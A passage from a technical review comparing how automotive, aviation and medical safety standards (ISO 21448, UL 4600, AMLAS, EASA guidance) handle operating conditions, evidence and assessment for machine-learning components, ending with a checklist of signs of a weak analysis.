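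The Good–Turing estimate is a partial statistical check. The team logs every event during trials in which a condition caused trouble. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If road trials produce 400 events of 60 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once, that chance is about 12/400, or 3%. If only four kinds have occurred exactly once after 800 events, it falls to about 0.5%.

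An assessor can ask for this figure and track whether it falls. It applies only to the same mix of places and seasons, and it counts only events that somebody noticed. It also doesn't account for severity, so a condition that appears once in ten years barely affects it, even if that condition kills many people.

### How conditions combine

Where ISO and EASA address dependencies, they mostly mean links between limits, such as a lower maximum speed in rain. In an interaction, by contrast, two permitted conditions together make the component fail, as when turbulence and dim light blurred the runway camera's picture. A developer could record every link between limits without looking for interactions.

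Of the three sectors' standards, ISO 14971 comes closest to addressing combinations of conditions. Clause 5.4 requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable combinations of events that could lead to a hazardous situation, but it doesn't specify which combinations to try first. Counting methods such as pairwise coverage help a team track what it has tested, but they give all pairs equal priority.

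Once there are data, comparing error rates can reveal an interaction between conditions. Say a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions, 0.5% in low sun and 0.3% on wet roads. If the two effects merely added up, the miss rate in low sun on a wet road would be 0.7%, and the team would expect one or two misses in 200 independent encounters. If it finds 12, the miss rate is about 6%, and the reflection off the road is probably causing misses that neither condition causes alone. So an assessor should ask for error rates under pairs of conditions, at least for the pairs the team's own engineers find plausible.

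### How fine the component's description must be

Hawkins and colleagues describe a trade-off in how detailed a domain description should be. A description that lists only "walls" may be too coarse for an office robot, because some sensors can't detect translucent ones. One that lists only "people" may be too coarse for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, because children differ from adults in ways that matter for safety. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations of conditions, and eventually there are too many to analyse.

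That leaves the developer to find the right level, and Werner and colleagues find EASA's guidance on this step limited too.

A workable rule is to split a category when its two parts have different error rates or different consequences, though this works only for distinctions that somebody has labelled. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 2,000 adults and 6 of 200 children in independent encounters. The combined miss rate is 0.7%, but the rate is 0.5% for adults and 3% for children. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.2% to 0.9% and 1.1% to 6.4%, don't overlap, so the split is worth keeping. With only 20 children in the test set, the team couldn't have detected this difference, and should collect more pictures of children rather than conclude that the distinction doesn't matter.

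### What evidence is enough

Aviation has numbers for failures of a whole system, but no sector has a general figure for how much data a learned component needs. In cars, even the principle behind the acceptable risk is open. Abbaspour and colleagues list four that carmakers may use under ISO 21448:

- GAMAB, a French abbreviation meaning that the new system is at least as good overall as what it replaces
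- positive risk balance, in which the safety benefits outweigh any new risks
- ALARP, which means reducing the risk as low as reasonably practicable
- minimum endogenous mortality, which compares the risk with the natural death rate

Comparing a car with human drivers can give a different result from requiring its risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A car that causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would pass the comparison, but it could still fail ALARP if a cheap radar would prevent half of the remaining deaths. An assessor should find out which principle the carmaker chose, and whether it chose before or after seeing the test results.

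ISO 34503 also leaves open what evidence should support individual limits. It has a clause on monitoring the attributes of a driving ODD (7.2 in the contents list of ISO (2023)), but the scope of the final draft excludes monitoring requirements and basic test procedures. A developer can therefore define rain in measurable terms without showing that the car measures it well.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 (current edition: UL, 2023) is a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is goal-based, so the developer has to produce a convincing safety case but chooses the design and most of the methods. It sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends using it with the newer ISO 5083 because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for Levels 3 to 5.

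Each clause lists "prompt elements", topics the developer has to consider. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, these have four grades, from mandatory to recommended. UL says the lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them.

UL's treatment of operating conditions is unusual because it doesn't let developers assume a structured environment. One of its examples is a farm field used as an overflow car park, with no markings and with cows and hay bales scattered about. If a vehicle can't cope with such places, its safety case must explicitly exclude them.

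Second, a developer who excludes a condition from the ODD must argue that the exclusion doesn't itself cause unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow may still meet an unforecast snow shower mid-trip. The developer has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that this will happen rarely enough where the vehicle operates.

Two safety cases can exclude snow in identical words and still leave very different risks, depending on the city. As an invented example, suppose a fleet makes a million trips a year and one in-lane stop in 500 injures somebody. In a mild city, unforecast snow forces an in-lane stop on one trip in 20,000, which gives 50 stops and 0.1 injuries a year. In a snowier city, it forces a stop on one trip in 500, which gives 2,000 stops and four injuries a year.

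The UL standard covers foreseeable misuse and abuse but leaves out a large issue, whether a human can supervise the vehicle effectively. For example, it covers a vehicle that promises ten seconds' warning before handing over control and gives less, but not whether ten seconds is enough. The developer of a Level 3 feature therefore has to find evidence on takeovers elsewhere.

UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor, who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case. A city that receives only the report would not learn how the developer dealt with snow.

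### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) also comes from York and covers only the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer fills in a template argument with claims and evidence.

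Operating conditions are set out in the first stage, in a written description of the environment. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in that environment, so an omission from the description weakens every argument below that claim. Paterson and colleagues want safety engineers and machine-learning developers to work out the description together, because either group alone may make assumptions that the other would reject.

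In the second stage, the conditions become features with ranges. BSI's traffic-sign example lists rain, fog, glare and other features in this way. The data must then include "each viable combination" of them. Six features with three or four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the developer decides which are viable. In the worked example, the developers had too few pictures with heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones.

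For verification, a separate team adds combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as fog with partly hidden signs in low light. This is good practice, but it won't find combinations that are hard only for the new network.

The developer also chooses the numbers. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and report a non-existent one in fewer than 1%. The 95% figure depends on how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, how many signs the car meets and how many frames it records of each. At ten frames per second, a 1% rate allows one false detection every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if later software ignores isolated detections.

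Teams have applied AMLAS in several sectors:

- The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients in intensive care. Setting the scope and the requirements was a major difficulty, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together.
- Borg and colleagues used it independently for automatic braking for pedestrians. They stressed the importance of context and added simulation.
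- In aerospace, Hawkins and colleagues applied every stage to a wildfire alert, with two hazards: missing a real fire and reporting a false one.
- A system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed a new hazardous condition after deployment. The software classified tissue correctly but marked too little of it, so the team reopened its hazard analysis.
- Murali (2026), in *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, described its use for naval cameras at the defence company Thales.

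These cases are evidence that people can use the method in very different settings. None of the reports compares it with another method, so they don't show that it finds a larger number of dangerous conditions. In the prostate case, the original list was incomplete, but the team had an argument they could go back to and correct. Paterson and colleagues themselves count precise safety metrics and the justification of data requirements among the open questions.

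### Whether leaving the method open is a fault

The argument for setting goals rather than prescribing methods is that prescribed methods become outdated and suit only some products. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) argues that the usual way of tracing hazards through a design works poorly for neural networks, and calls for a flexible approach. UL 4600, for example, does not require lidar, but the developer must argue that its chosen sensors will detect the relevant objects within the ODD.

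A team could also easily satisfy a fixed rule without achieving its purpose. If a standard required 10,000 pictures of rain, a team could take them all on one wet afternoon. EASA's MLEAP project found no reliable general measure of completeness, so a committee would have little evidence for any number it set today.

The argument against leaving the choice of method open is that a developer can pick an undemanding one and the assessor has no clause to cite in refusing it. Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) published objectives for autonomous systems in any sector, using words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". The club expects users to explain and justify how they read these words, which helps only if somebody challenges the explanation. It also conceded that the objectives had not been "proven through use", and it did not distinguish them by severity. A later revision added information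 on which techniques suit which level of criticality, a step towards prescription.

A safety case can pass without finding the danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people working on it assumed that the Nimrod, which had been flying for decades, was already safe.

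Neither side's argument justifies leaving out disclosure requirements. A standard can leave the method open and still require the developer to state the bin widths behind a coverage figure, the conditions it considered and rejected, and whether an error rate is calculated per picture or per encounter. These requirements don't depend on the technology, and they would give an assessor grounds for refusal. UL 4600 already takes this approach to exclusions. Not requiring a specific number of pictures is defensible for now, but there seems to be no good reason to let a developer report "100% coverage" without stating what was covered.

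### What each sector could borrow

Aviation and medicine could both use the car industry's search for triggering conditions, which would transfer to the runway camera almost unchanged. EASA's procedure looks for conditions in which test errors cluster, so it would miss wet runways facing the sun if the test set contains none. Asking first what blinds the camera would bring up that condition before anyone collects data. Murali's naval project has already used the method, taken from ISO 21448, to find unsuitable operating environments.

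For the sepsis alert, the team would ask what could make each input old, missing or different in meaning. They would probably find the laboratory's new analyser, which usability scenarios tend to miss. The method would work less well for a change in the mix of patients, because a triggering condition belongs to a particular scenario and a changed mix is visible only across hundreds of records.

Aviation's two-level domain would suit medicine well. "Adults on general wards" could become input limits such as "a lactate result less than six hours old, temperature in Celsius and a full set of vital signs in the past four hours". These limits are easier to write than limits for a camera, because the alert receives a short list of numbers. The obstacle is organisational. In aviation, a derived requirement goes back to system engineers, who can change the system or its limits, but a device manufacturer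 can't make a hospital's laboratory work faster. It can put the limit on the label, but the limit will protect patients only if someone checks it at installation and the software enforces it afterwards.

Carmakers already refine the input space under ISO/PAS 8800, so they would need to adopt only EASA's practice of tracing each component limit to a system limit.

Medical standards contribute a broad view of users. ISO 14971 covers even deliberate misuse if ordinary human behaviour makes it foreseeable. Carmakers could easily adopt that definition, and would then have to analyse the driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel, a case some experts consider outside ISO 21448. Usability testing transfers less well to cars, because an hour in a simulator can show whether drivers misread a warning but not whether they stop paying attention after six months without an incident.

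Aviation has less need to analyse untrained users, since pilots are licensed and trained on their equipment. But a medical user profile also records working conditions, and fatigue and workload affect pilots as much as they affect nurses. Working conditions would be worth adding to aviation's analysis because the draft ED-324/ARP6983 leaves out human factors.

### Signs of a weak analysis

The numbers match the questions in the table.

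1. The list contains only the permitted conditions, with no record of what the team considered and rejected.
2. Every entry comes from a published taxonomy. Somebody who uses or maintains the product would normally add a few that no taxonomy contains, such as insects on the lens or a laboratory that closes at 10 p.m.
3. Each limit stands alone. The assessor can pick the extremes of two ranges and ask whether the product may really operate there. If the answer is "obviously not", the analysis lacks a rule.
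4. The entries describe errors instead of causes, as in "the detector misjudges the distance". Another bad sign is that the list hasn't changed since the team trained its first model, because test errors almost always suggest new conditions.
5. The component's limits became narrower after each disappointing test, but the system's domain stayed the same, and the analysis doesn't say what covers the difference.
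6. The expert review found nothing to add. Either the list was remarkably good or the reviewers had too little time, and the assessor should ask who they were and what they read.
7. The target is a round number with no derivation, or an accuracy figure with no unit. "99%" could refer to pictures, encounters, patients or hours.
8. The users are "trained clinicians" or "attentive drivers". The analysis should also describe them tired, busy and inclined to trust a product that has worked well for months.
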